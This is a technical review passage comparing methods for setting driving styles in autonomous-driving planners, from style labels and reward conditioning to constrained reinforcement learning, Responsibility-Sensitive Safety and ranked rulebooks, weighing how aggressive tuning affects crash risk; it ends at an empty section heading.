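Hao and colleagues gave the label to a planner called DiffusionDrive as an extra input, and its score rose from 79.33 to 84.10. When they entered "conservative" for every scene, it still scored 83.90, so using the correct labels accounted for only 0.20 of the 4.77-point gain. The score is a weak test of whether a planner can follow a requested style, partly because, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't penalise driving that is too safe or too smooth.

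*Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a problem with the labels themselves. In the scenes labelled conservative, the median speed was 0.45 metres per second, and more than three quarters of the cars were moving at less than 2 metres per second. Many were presumably waiting at a light or in a queue, where a bold driver would have waited too. The labels explained only 0.6% of the variation in peak acceleration and 1.2% in peak braking.

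Zheng and colleagues instead treat each planner as a driver and compare what different planners do in the same scenes. They first discard trajectories that fail checks on collisions, road edges, time to collision and progress. They then calculate a harshness score from four quantities $f$, which are peak acceleration, peak braking, and jerk forwards and sideways:

$$H = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{f}\frac{m_f(\text{planner}) - m_f(\text{human})}{\sigma_f}$$

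Here $m_f$ is the median over all scenes, and $\sigma_f$ is how much that median varies between drivers. Recorded human driving has a score of 0. A second score, for closeness, combines headway, time to collision and the distances to objects and vulnerable road users.

Comparing 16 drivers (15 planners and the human recordings), Zheng and colleagues found that the driver accounted for 46% of the variation in sideways jerk but only 0.5% of the variation in average speed. They conclude that the road and traffic determine speed, but drivers can differ consistently in speed even when the driver accounts for so little of the variation. For example, if speeds vary between scenes with a standard deviation of 5 metres per second, and one driver is always 0.7 metres per second faster than another, the driver accounts for 0.5% of the variation. Speed can still be a useful measure of style if drivers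 are compared scene by scene.

Harsher driving isn't necessarily riskier. Zheng and colleagues' harshest style scored 3.24 for harshness and had a no-collision score of 99.5 on NAVSIM, compared with 0.05 and 97.5 for their smoothest. Some of the harshness may also be roughness in the planner's output, which is a lack of skill. The closeness score is nearer to what most people mean by aggressive driving, but Zheng and colleagues consider it preliminary. All six styles they trained, including the smooth ones, came closer to other road users than the human drivers did.

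### Four ways to change the style

| Method | What sets the style | What a new style needs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate planner for each style | The choice of planner | New examples and more training |
| Reward conditioning | Reward weights, given to the planner as inputs | New weights, within the range used in training |
| User profile and spoken instructions | A questionnaire and a sentence | A new questionnaire or sentence |
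| Guidance during planning | A formula that adjusts the plan as the planner generates it | A new target in the formula |

TrajHF, for example, is a separate planner tuned only for aggressive driving. Its style is fixed, so a carmaker would have to train and test another planner for each additional style.

Zheng and colleagues do this more efficiently by keeping one shared planner and training a small set of extra weights for each style. Each style is copied from a different published planner. Engineers can then apply a style at partial strength or mix several. At strengths of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the harshest style had harshness scores of 0.47, 0.53, 1.50, 2.78 and 3.24, so raising the strength from 0 to 25% had almost no effect. Mixing is uneven too. A blend of 60% of the harshest style and 40% of the smoothest scored 2.66, whereas simply averaging their effects would give about 1.96.

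That blend also had the highest PDMS they found, 95.4 out of 100. The score is partly due to the final selection step, which uses a version of the PDM score to pick among 16 candidates. It is also probably slightly too high, because it is the best result from many settings they compared on the test scenes.

### Gigaflow and reward conditioning

Gigaflow (2025) trained one planner by self-play, with each simulated car receiving its own randomly drawn reward weights $w$. The planner receives these weights along with its view of the scene, and training maximises the reward that they define:

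$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid o_t,\,w)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t;\,w)\Big]$$

This way, one network learns to drive under many different rewards, and an engineer can later choose the weights for the real car. Training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). In a long self-play test, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Engineers still have to design the reward when using conditioning, but they now choose a range of weights instead of a single set.

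The smaller reproduction by Sisask and colleagues shows how the weights change the reward. A car earns 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches, and it has up to eight waypoints. If it hits another vehicle at 10 metres per second, it loses twice its collision weight, which lies between 0 and 1. That is 2 points at a weight of 1, as much as eight waypoints earn, but only 0.1 points at a weight of 0.05, less than half the reward for one waypoint.

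The cars responded to these differences. Late in training, cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs of cars include such a car. Cars also kept close to whatever lane position their weights rewarded. But raising the off-road penalty beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference.

A driver who cares little about crashing is reckless, not assertive in the sense a passenger means. Sisask and colleagues created cars that drove this way to give the planner varied traffic to learn from, but set nearly all the weights to their maximum for testing. Rowe and colleagues also randomised the weights during training, then fixed them at one "careful-driver" setting. Neither team tested a range of styles for passengers to choose from.

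This flexibility can make the planner worse at driving. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained a planner by ordinary self-play and another that also received three reward weights, for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road:

| Result | No conditioning | Gigaflow-style conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal without a collision | 99.29% | 94.70% |
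| Collided | 1.92% | 4.60% |
| Left the road | 0.87% | 4.30% |
| Reached the goal without a collision, nuPlan scenes | 97.97% | 91.82% |

Marvi and colleagues call the loss a "diversity tax" and attribute it to the planner having to represent incompatible objectives. The size of the loss may depend on scale. They trained each small network for about nine hours on a single processor, and a network that has to learn many driving styles gets less training on each. Gigaflow trained a larger network on far more experience, and it drove very well with conditioning. Nobody has published the same comparison at Gigaflow's scale.

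The paper's own method reached 99.41%, slightly better than no conditioning. Its input switches between normal driving and a role that seeks out interactions likely to confuse nearby cars. This is useful only in training, so the method doesn't offer passengers a choice of style.

### When caution is a lack of skill

A reward-conditioned planner can also use its bold settings to improve its normal one. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, started with a planner that had already trained on 100 billion simulated steps. On its normal setting, it ran out of time in 23% of tests on interactive scenes, often because it kept waiting for a gap. CounterPlay works on such failures as follows:

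1. The software goes back to an earlier moment in the failed drive, when the planner's own estimate of its future reward was still fairly high.
2. The planner tries again from there in five styles, from cautious to aggressive.
3. The software keeps a retry only if the car reaches its goal safely and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that didn't before, or does so earlier.
4. It repeats the best retry with fresh randomness. If that works too, the planner learns to drive the same way on its normal setting.

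This extra training used 1% as many steps as the original training. In the results below, a drive scores zero if the car misses its goal, leaves the road or causes a collision. Otherwise, the score, out of 100, depends on comfort and lane position.

| Style setting | Score before | At-fault collisions before | Score after | At-fault collisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58.5 | 3.75% | 66.6 | 2.57% |
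| Halfway | 64.2 | 4.03% | 73.6 | 1.79% |
| Aggressive | 69.9 | 4.38% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

Before the extra training, bolder settings scored higher but had more collisions, the expected trade-off between progress and safety. After the training, every setting scored higher and had fewer collisions than before. Some of the original planner's apparent caution was therefore a lack of skill, like staying behind a cyclist when there is ample room to pass.

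Changing style during the retries was essential. When the planner retried in the style that had just failed, it scored only 59.8 on its normal setting. Ordinary further training cut at-fault collisions on that setting even more, to 2.17%, but left the score at 58.7.

The normal setting learned from retries in bolder styles, so it may also have become bolder. Wei and colleagues don't report headways or accepted gaps, which would help show whether it did. A carmaker using this method would need to measure the style again after training, or its "normal" setting could drift unnoticed.

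### A profile and a spoken instruction

Few passengers could say what their collision weight should be, so *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets them fill in a questionnaire and speak to the car. Thirty people answered questions about their background, driving history and usual trips, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a stretch of driving. Training makes the two lists similar when they belong to the same person and different when they don't. The system can then predict how a new user drives from their answers alone.

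The planner proposes a speed and steering angle, and an extra component adjusts both to suit the profile and the instruction. This component learns by GRPO. For instructions such as "I'm late for work", the reward is

$$R = w_s R_{\text{safety}} + w_e R_{\text{efficiency}} + w_c R_{\text{comfort}}$$

$R_{\text{safety}}$ is 1 if the time to collision is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{efficiency}}$ is highest at a preferred speed, and $R_{\text{comfort}}$ is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits. GPT-5 proposes the weights, thresholds and preferred speed for each instruction and scenario, and human experts review them.

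An instruction changes what counts as safe by changing the time-to-collision threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 seconds for "I'm late" and 4 seconds for "I'm tired" (invented figures). A car 3 seconds from hitting the cyclist then earns the full safety reward under the first instruction and none under the second. A car just below the threshold also gets the same zero safety reward as one about to crash.

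Wang and colleagues tested the planner on Bench2Drive and ended each route at the first collision. They also trained a version with fixed weights, in which only the thresholds depended on the style:

| Version and instruction | Success rate | Average speed | Distance to vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights, aggressive | 67.4% | 7.7 m/s | 26.4 m |
| Adaptive weights, neutral | 71.0% | 6.3 m/s | 27.6 m |
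| Adaptive weights, conservative | 71.6% | 6.2 m/s | 30.1 m |
| Fixed weights, aggressive | 71.0% | 7.9 m/s | 26.5 m |
| Fixed weights, neutral | 70.6% | 7.7 m/s | 26.6 m |
| Fixed weights, conservative | 71.1% | 7.8 m/s | 26.9 m |

With adaptive weights, the instructions clearly change the driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead is only 12% shorter in the aggressive style than in the conservative style, but the car is also faster. Dividing distance by speed gives a headway of about 3.4 seconds in the aggressive style, 30% shorter than the 4.9 seconds in the conservative style. With fixed weights, the three instructions produce nearly the same driving.

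The aggressive style failed on 32.6% of routes and the conservative style on 28.4%. Wang and colleagues don't report collisions separately, so it isn't clear how many of the extra failures were crashes, and the four-point gap could partly be chance. Speed alone doesn't explain the gap, because the fixed-weight version drove just as fast under every instruction and failed on only about 29% of routes. A more likely cause is that the aggressive instructions gave more weight to efficiency and therefore less to safety and comfort.

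The effects of a driver's profile and an instruction can also add up. In emergency-braking scenarios, telling the car to be aggressive lowered the driving score from 95 to 84 for one driver whose profile was already bold. For the three other drivers in that test, the score fell by two points or less. The test used only three routes per scenario type, so one bad drive could account for the larger drop.

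### What the Drive My Way evaluators rated

Ten evaluators compared recordings of drivers with the planner's driving under those drivers' profiles. For two drivers whose recordings were in the training data, they rated the similarity 8.7 and 8.3 out of 10. For two new drivers, the ratings were 7.8 and 8.0, compared with 3.9 and 3.5 for an earlier method that takes preference weights for speed and comfort. This is good evidence that the planner can imitate a person's style from a questionnaire, at least in simulation. But Basu and colleagues found that passengers often prefer a more defensive style than their own, so they may not want a close imitation.

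A separate group of five rated how well short clips followed an instruction, and also their comfort, efficiency and apparent safety. Drive My Way did better than a version that received only a style label, which in turn did better than the original planner. Here are the ratings for Drive My Way's overtaking clips:

| Evaluator | Conservative clip | Neutral clip | Aggressive clip |
|---|---|---|---|
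| 1 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Evaluators 1 and 4 gave the conservative clips their highest ratings, and evaluators 2 and 5 preferred the aggressive ones. These preferences held across all four scenario types and all three planners. The evaluators apparently rated the clips by their own taste in driving as well as by how well they matched the instruction. An average over five people therefore depends on how many of them like aggressive driving.

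### Guiding the plan as it forms

Software can also push a diffusion planner's denoising steps toward a desired style. Pei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model*, do this in their SDD Planner, which also receives a style label as an input. At each denoising step $t$, they change the direction in which the planner would move the noisy trajectory $x_t$:

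$$\tilde{s}(x_t,t) = s_\theta(x_t,t) - \lambda(t)\,\nabla_{x_t} E(x_t,t)$$

The planner's own direction is $s_\theta$, and $E$ is a cost that the push reduces. The strength $\lambda$ falls from 1.5 at the start to 0.3 at the end, so guidance has most influence while the manoeuvre is still undecided. The cost is a weighted average of two parts. One increases as the car gets closer to obstacles:

$$E_{\text{collision}} = \sum_{k}\sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{i,k}^2}{2.5^2}\right)$$

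where $d_{i,k}$ is the distance in metres to obstacle $i$ at point $k$ of the plan. The other part is the squared difference between the planned speed and the style's target speed, each divided by the speed limit. For the aggressive style, the target is 1.1 times the limit, so part of what the planner treats as style is speeding.

In a 50 km/h zone, the aggressive target is 55 km/h. Following a cyclist at 18 km/h then has a speed cost of 0.55 at every point of the plan, compared with 0.19 for a target of 40 km/h. Passing 1.5 metres from the cyclist has a collision cost of about 0.70, but only while the car is alongside. Before weighting, the higher target therefore makes passing much more attractive. The weights change with traffic density, road curvature and the distance and speed of other road users.

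Pei and colleagues say that the planner adapts to different styles "without compromising core safety requirements". Their results on the StyleDrive benchmark don't quite support this. The table also includes Hao and colleagues' DiffusionDrive, which receives a style label but no guidance:

| Planner and fixed style | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
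| SDD, aggressive | 97.34 | 91.86 | 84.11 | 82.92 |
| SDD, normal | 97.65 | 92.11 | 84.19 | 83.32 |
| SDD, conservative | 98.26 | 94.99 | 81.53 | 83.91 |
| DiffusionDrive, aggressive | 97.38 | 92.01 | 84.01 | 83.04 |
| DiffusionDrive, normal | 97.66 | 92.16 | 84.21 | 83.52 |
| DiffusionDrive, conservative | 98.23 | 94.98 | 81.36 | 83.90 |

SDD's aggressive style loses 2.66 points to collisions, about 50% more than the 1.74 its conservative style loses. The aggressive style also scores no higher than the normal style on progress. The benchmark adjusts its progress measure to the style, so the car may still have covered more ground, but the table shows no benefit to offset the extra collisions.

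The guidance also adds little on this benchmark. Pei and colleagues report a gain of 3.9 over the strongest baseline, but none of their baselines received a style label. When both models received the correct label in each scene, SDD scored 84.23 and DiffusionDrive 84.10. On nuPlan, fixing the weights of the two costs lowered SDD's score from 91.83 to 80.70. That is better evidence for adaptive guidance, but it supports using the guidance to drive well rather than to control style.

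A compressed version of SDD also ran on a real car and took about 93 milliseconds to produce each plan. On the conservative setting, the car waited for an oncoming SUV and then used the opposite lane to get round a pedestrian. On the aggressive setting, it crossed two lanes and merged in front of a vehicle that gave way. Pei and colleagues didn't run both settings in the same situation, so the tests can't show how much of the difference came from the style setting.

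## Safety as a weight or as a limit

An aggressive setting may change the car's driving only within margins a careful driver would accept, or it may also raise the risk of a crash, depending on how the reward treats safety. Engineers can make safety one term in a weighted sum, a multiplier that can reduce the whole score to zero, or a limit that applies whatever the driving style.

### The price of a crash

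In a weighted sum, a crash has a price. Suppose that passing the cyclist saves 8 seconds, each second is worth 1 point, and a crash costs 20,000 points. If passing adds a crash risk of $p$, the planner gains by passing when

$$8 > 20{,}000\,p$$

The planner therefore accepts any risk below 1 in 2,500. If an engineer triples the value of time to create an aggressive style, this threshold rises to about 1 in 833. The engineer may only have wanted the car to hurry, but it will also accept three times the risk.

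Both risks are large. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the average human crash rate at 3 per million miles. At that rate, a single pass with a 1 in 2,500 risk of a crash is as risky as 133 miles of ordinary driving, and one with a 1 in 833 risk is as risky as 400 miles. Knox and colleagues found similar leniency in published rewards.

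Raising the crash penalty to 60,000 would bring the aggressive style back to 1 in 2,500, but engineers would have to correct the penalty for every style. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026) sets conservative, moderate and aggressive styles through reward weights and describes the results as different trade-offs between safety and efficiency.

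### A score that can drop to zero

PDMS uses multipliers, so hitting another road user makes the score zero. This works well when the outcome of a plan is already known, as it is when the plan is scored against a recording. On the road, whether a plan will end in a collision is uncertain, and a score of zero may then be too mild a penalty.

In the earlier example, following the cyclist scored 0.75 and a clean pass scored 1. If the pass ends in a crash with probability $p$, its expected score is $1-p$, which is higher than 0.75 whenever the crash risk is below 25%. This threshold is 625 times the one under the weighted sum. Under PDMS, a crash can lose the planner at most the score for one scene.

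Changing the driving style still changes the accepted risk. If an engineer triples the weight on progress, the score for following falls to 0.59, so passing has a higher expected score whenever the crash risk is below 41%. Planners that learn from PDMS, such as DriveDPO, won't necessarily take such risks, but the score doesn't discourage them from doing so.

*RefineDrive* (2026) cautions that planners with similar PDMS totals may differ in safety, because points for progress can offset points lost for collisions. *CARE-Drive* (2026) adds a reward for progress that counts only when the plan is safe, to try to prevent this. The added reward raised PDMS by only 0.10, to 88.84, and doubling its weight lowered the score to slightly below that of the version without it.

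### A limit within which style can vary

The third design takes crash risk out of the sum. The planner maximises its reward $R$ only among ways of driving whose crash risk stays below a limit $\delta$:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{crash}) \le \delta$$

Here are three possible passes, with the expected points each one gains over following under the weighted sum:

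| Crash risk of the pass | Normal style | Aggressive style | With a limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | +7.9 | +23.9 | Allowed |
| 1 in 2,000 | −2 | +14 | Blocked |
| 1 in 500 | −32 | −16 | Blocked |

Under the weighted sum, the aggressive style makes the second pass and the normal style doesn't. The limit blocks that pass for both but still lets the styles differ on the first one. If the swerve and acceleration are unpleasant enough to lower the first pass's score by 10 points, the normal style follows the cyclist and the aggressive style passes, and both choices are safe.

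The safety limit has to be the same for every driving style. Drive My Way doesn't meet this condition because its time-to-collision threshold depends on the passenger's instruction.

A limit can also be too tight. At 1 in a million, the car could not make even the safest pass in the table. Following a cyclist at 18 km/h for 3 kilometres takes 10 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes at 50 km/h, and also delays everyone behind the car. If following carries some risk as well, perhaps from impatient drivers behind, there may be no option that satisfies the limit, and the formula doesn't determine what the car should do in that case.

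### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into training. The usual method gives each kind of violation a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price:

$$\max_\theta\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\theta) - d\big)$$

$J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is how often the planner violates the limit, and $d$ is how often it may do so. The multiplier rises while violations are too frequent and falls once they are rare enough, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose a crash penalty of 20,000 were just enough to meet the limit. If an engineer then tripled the value of time, crashes would at first become more frequent, and the multiplier would climb toward 60,000, bringing them back down.

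Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared all three designs. They started with one planner trained by imitation, tuned it with GRPO in several ways, and tested the results on difficult NAVSIM scenes. The score is EPDMS, NAVSIM's extended score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Treatment of safety | Score | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the road | Progress |
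|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.445 | 0.891 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| Weighted sum, best version | 0.623 | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 |
| Multiplier (EPDMS as the reward) | 0.612 | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Limit | 0.774 | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 |

With the weighted sums and the multiplier, the planner made more progress and caused more collisions. Training with the multiplier even lowered the score used as its reward. Girgis and colleagues blame the weak learning signal, since a plan that fails one check by a few centimetres gets the same zero as one that fails every check.

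Treating safety as a limit gave the best score, but the planner made somewhat less progress. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, while collisions hardly changed. Part of the gain came from a change to GRPO. Normally GRPO adds up the rewards and penalties and then divides by the spread of the totals, so raising one multiplier also changes how much the other terms count. Girgis and colleagues standardised each term separately before adding them, which raised the score from 0.743 to 0.774.

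However, the planner didn't stay within its limits. The target was 99% compliance with each constraint, but the car had an at-fault collision in 4.3% of scenes and left the road in 7.2%. In synthetic follow-up scenes, which test whether a planner can correct its course, the at-fault collision rate was 14.7%. Even the target was lenient, since one collision per hundred four-second scenes is about one every seven minutes, although these scenes are much harder than ordinary driving.

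The standard method also limits only the average crash rate. A planner could meet a limit of 1 crash in 1,000 scenes while crashing in 1 of every 10 scenes with cyclists, if those scenes were 1% of the total and it never crashed in the others. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant with a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each situation $s$. If one network learned several driving styles under a single limit, its cautious driving could also offset crashes in the aggressive style, so each style would need its own limit.

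### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A very low crash probability is hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 passes end in a crash, a carmaker would need about 300,000 crash-free passes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua raise the same objection to proving safety by mileage in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They estimate that demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take 30 billion miles, and they say the count would have to restart after any change to the planning software.

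Their alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. It replaces the probability with distances that the car can calculate at every moment. For a car following another vehicle, the safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

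Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can ($b_{\max}$), while the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, $a$ is 2 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², the safe distance is about 14 metres, a headway of 1 second. At 4 m/s² it is 23 metres. The safe distance therefore depends on the chosen parameters, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave that choice to discussion with regulators.

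RSS calculates a sideways distance in a similar way. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. While the car is alongside the cyclist, there is no lengthways gap, so the pass is safe only if the sideways gap is wide enough.

When a situation becomes dangerous, the car must make a "proper response", such as braking. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to combine this response with a planner that has no safety guarantees. The planner drives while the distances are safe, a simple backup controller takes over when they aren't, and the planner resumes once there is a comfortable margin. An aggressive planner could then use any driving style within the safe distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023)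 gives a machine-checked proof for the longitudinal rules.

The proof depends on assumptions that can fail on the road:

- Other road users have to follow the rules too. *Vision Zero* (2019) says the guarantee holds "when all agents comply with RSS". A cyclist who suddenly swerves into the car's path may not.
- The car has to measure distances, speeds and grip correctly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from the one on flat, dry road. If the car in the example always assumed that it could brake at only 1.5 m/s², it would need 69 metres at 50 km/h, and few people would want to use it.
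- The aim is to avoid causing crashes, which isn't the same as avoiding them. A car with traffic on all sides can't stop another driver from hitting it.

Liu and colleagues' tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system, show why the last difference matters, although they weren't tests of RSS. In simulated city traffic, when Autoware had priority in a roundabout, it didn't slow down for drivers who clearly weren't going to yield, and reacted only once they were in its path. Several crashes happened this way. On a test track with a real car and virtual traffic, Autoware also hit a car that ran a red light. The other driver was to blame each time, but a more cautious driver might have avoided the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a car to compensate for other drivers' "reasonable mistakes", so how well RSS handles such cases depends on which mistakes count as reasonable.

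### Ranked rulebooks

Sometimes a car can't satisfy every rule. For instance, passing a cyclist may mean crossing a solid line, while staying behind means blocking an ambulance. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) ranks the rules by importance. Under *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the better of two trajectories is the one for which the most important rule it breaks ranks lower. If the two are equal at that level, the software compares them on the next rule down.

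A strict ranking can make a car drive extremely cautiously. Suppose avoiding collisions ranks first and progress ranks last, and the crash risk is 1 in 1,000,000 for following the cyclist and 1 in 900,000 for passing. The car will then never pass, because no amount of progress can outweigh even a tiny increase in crash risk.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, avoids this by giving each rule an acceptable level of risk $\gamma_i$. If a policy $\pi$ has risk $q_i(\pi)$ on rule $i$, only the excess counts:

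$$e_i(\pi) = \max\{q_i(\pi) - \gamma_i,\; 0\}$$

With an acceptable crash risk of 1 in 100,000, following and passing both have zero excess risk, so the car chooses between them using the next rule. Style preferences can go near the bottom of the list, where they can't override safety. If no policy meets the threshold, the car picks the one with the smallest excess, whereas a plain limit doesn't specify what to do in that case.

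The method needs a reliable estimate of each risk and a known bound on how quickly that risk can change as the policy changes. It searches by dividing the possible policies into boxes and discarding those that can't contain the best one. This works when a few numbers describe the policy. But a plan with eight waypoints has 16 coordinates, so halving a box along each of them produces 65,536 smaller boxes. Wongpiromsarn tested the method on an artificial problem and a simulated highway merge, both very different from city traffic.

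People also have to agree on the order of priorities. Whether a car may cross a solid line to leave a cyclist more room is partly a legal question, and the original rulebooks leave some priorities unspecified by design.

### Filtering plans before the car drives them

A generative planner can produce many candidates and let separate software reject the dangerous ones. Filtering doesn't require retraining, so a carmaker could use the same filter for every driving style. *SAFER* (2026) evaluates plans in a similar way. Every tenth of a second, it uses a learned model to predict the results of 135 short action sequences, along with a learned estimate of the risk. It concentrates its sampling on the best 16, repeats the process, and carries out only the first action of the plan it chooses.

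A filter is limited by the accuracy of its predictions, and it becomes more likely to accept a dangerous plan as the number of candidates grows. Suppose that a filter wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous plans, independently of one another. If a planner proposes 100 dangerous passes, there is a 63% chance that the filter accepts at least one. An aggressive style increases the risk, because the planner then selects the fastest plan that the filter accepts, and a dangerous pass is often faster than a safe one.

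This may partly explain why Pei and colleagues' SDD Planner caused more collisions on its aggressive setting. The planner corrects or removes candidates that break safety constraints, then chooses among the rest by a weighted sum of collision, speed and comfort costs. Pei and colleagues don't report how many dangerous candidates the filter missed, so the increase could also come from their guidance method.

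The filter also works only if at least one action passes it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* also describes a "safety layer", which instead replaces the planner's action with the closest one it estimates to be safe. That estimate is a linear approximation, which may be least accurate for the large corrections that an emergency requires.

### Does aggressive tuning keep the car safe?

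Pei and colleagues and the original TrajHF paper both say their planners stay safe while changing style. However, SDD had more collisions on its aggressive setting, and TrajHF's aggressive planner had no published safety test. This doesn't prove that assertive planners are always dangerous.

Research on human drivers links crashes most clearly to speed. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) describes a study of more than 900 crashes in cars with recording equipment. Driving well above the speed limit made a crash about 13 times as likely. According to Young's *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, that category included driving too fast for the conditions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of going slightly over the limit. An earlier, smaller study found that speeding nearly tripled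 the odds of a crash and aggressive driving more than doubled them, according to the trade magazine Work Truck.

The evidence on other aggressive habits is weaker:

| Study | Linked to crashes | No clear link |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Tech, over 900 crashes | Speeding, sudden or improper braking | Following too closely, which was rare in the crashes |
| University of Waterloo, 28 million trips | Speeding | Hard braking, acceleration and cornering |
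| Truck drivers in Iran | Anger (4% higher odds per point), less careful driving | Risky and high-speed styles |

These habits may still be unsafe despite the null results. A habit can be rare in crashes because few people have it. University of Waterloo's *Speed identified as the best predictor of car crashes* mentions 28 million trips, but Safety+Health's *Speeding is the greatest indicator of crash risk, researchers say* reports that the comparison was between 28 vehicles that crashed and 20 that didn't. Only a very strong effect would show up in a sample that small. *Prevalence and factors associated with road traffic crashes among truck drivers* measured driving style by questionnaire and found that each extra point for careful driving was associated with 5% lower odds of a crash. Drivers may also have become more careful, or angrier, after crashing.

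These figures don't transfer directly to a planner, because people who speed may also be drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But a faster car still needs more distance to stop, whoever or whatever is driving. Suppose a car at 50 km/h responds in half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² and stops just short of a fallen cyclist. At 55 km/h, the target speed of SDD's aggressive style on such a road, the same car would hit the cyclist at about 25 km/h.

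A bolder planner can still be safe if it saves time in other ways. *DriveZero* reports that its teacher, which receives the exact positions of other road users, scored 91.5 for progress on NAVSIM, compared with 87.5 for human drivers. The teacher also avoided at-fault collisions in nearly every scene, scoring 99.8, and its PDMS was 95.8. As with Wei and colleagues' CounterPlay, reinforcement learning probably made the planner more skilful as well as bolder.

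A car can also drive aggressively in some situations and cautiously in others. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, trained an aggressive planner and a timid one by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to switch between them. In simulated near-accidents, the combined planner crashed less often than the aggressive one, and it crashed about as often as the timid one but finished sooner. It mostly chose the timid planner where a collision was likely. In a lane-merging test, 49 people rated its driving higher than either planner's alone. The experiment can't show how dangerous aggressive driving is in general, because the researchers designed the aggressive planner to favour speed over safety.

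### When caution is dangerous

Autoware shows that defensive driving is not always safer. Liu and colleagues tested it on 14 driving skills, and it passed six, in most cases while driving very cautiously. It overreacted to 81% of vehicles that cut in front of it, and usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left a crossing. Yet in about 3,500 simulated laps of a town, its estimated crash rate was one per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

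Long following gaps didn't help when Autoware misjudged an oncoming vehicle or a driver entering a roundabout. The estimate has limits because it comes from simulated traffic designed to provoke mistakes, corrected for how rarely such situations occur. Autoware also received the exact positions of other road users, so errors in locating them can't explain its crashes. It is research software and isn't representative of the software in commercial cars.

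Autoware's caution also blocked traffic. At one junction, it had a green light for a left turn but stopped and held up the vehicles behind it. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive straight through a red light. The stop was a mistake, though a passenger might have taken it for a defensive driving style. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned in 2017 that overly defensive driving would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

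Needless braking can cause rear-end collisions as well. Suppose a driver is following a self-driving car at 50 km/h with a gap of 14 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the driver can brake harder and stop in time. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver can only match that, the driver hits the car, because stopping in time would take a gap of 21 metres. A planner that brakes hard whenever the cyclist wobbles therefore moves some of the risk to the people behind it.

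Safety scores can miss rear-end collisions that follow needless braking, because the driver behind is usually at fault and PDMS counts only collisions that the planner is at fault for. Liu and colleagues include rear-end collisions among Autoware's crashes, but don't separate those that followed needless braking. It is therefore unclear how much these collisions offset the benefit of a defensive driving style.

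### Fewer ways out of trouble

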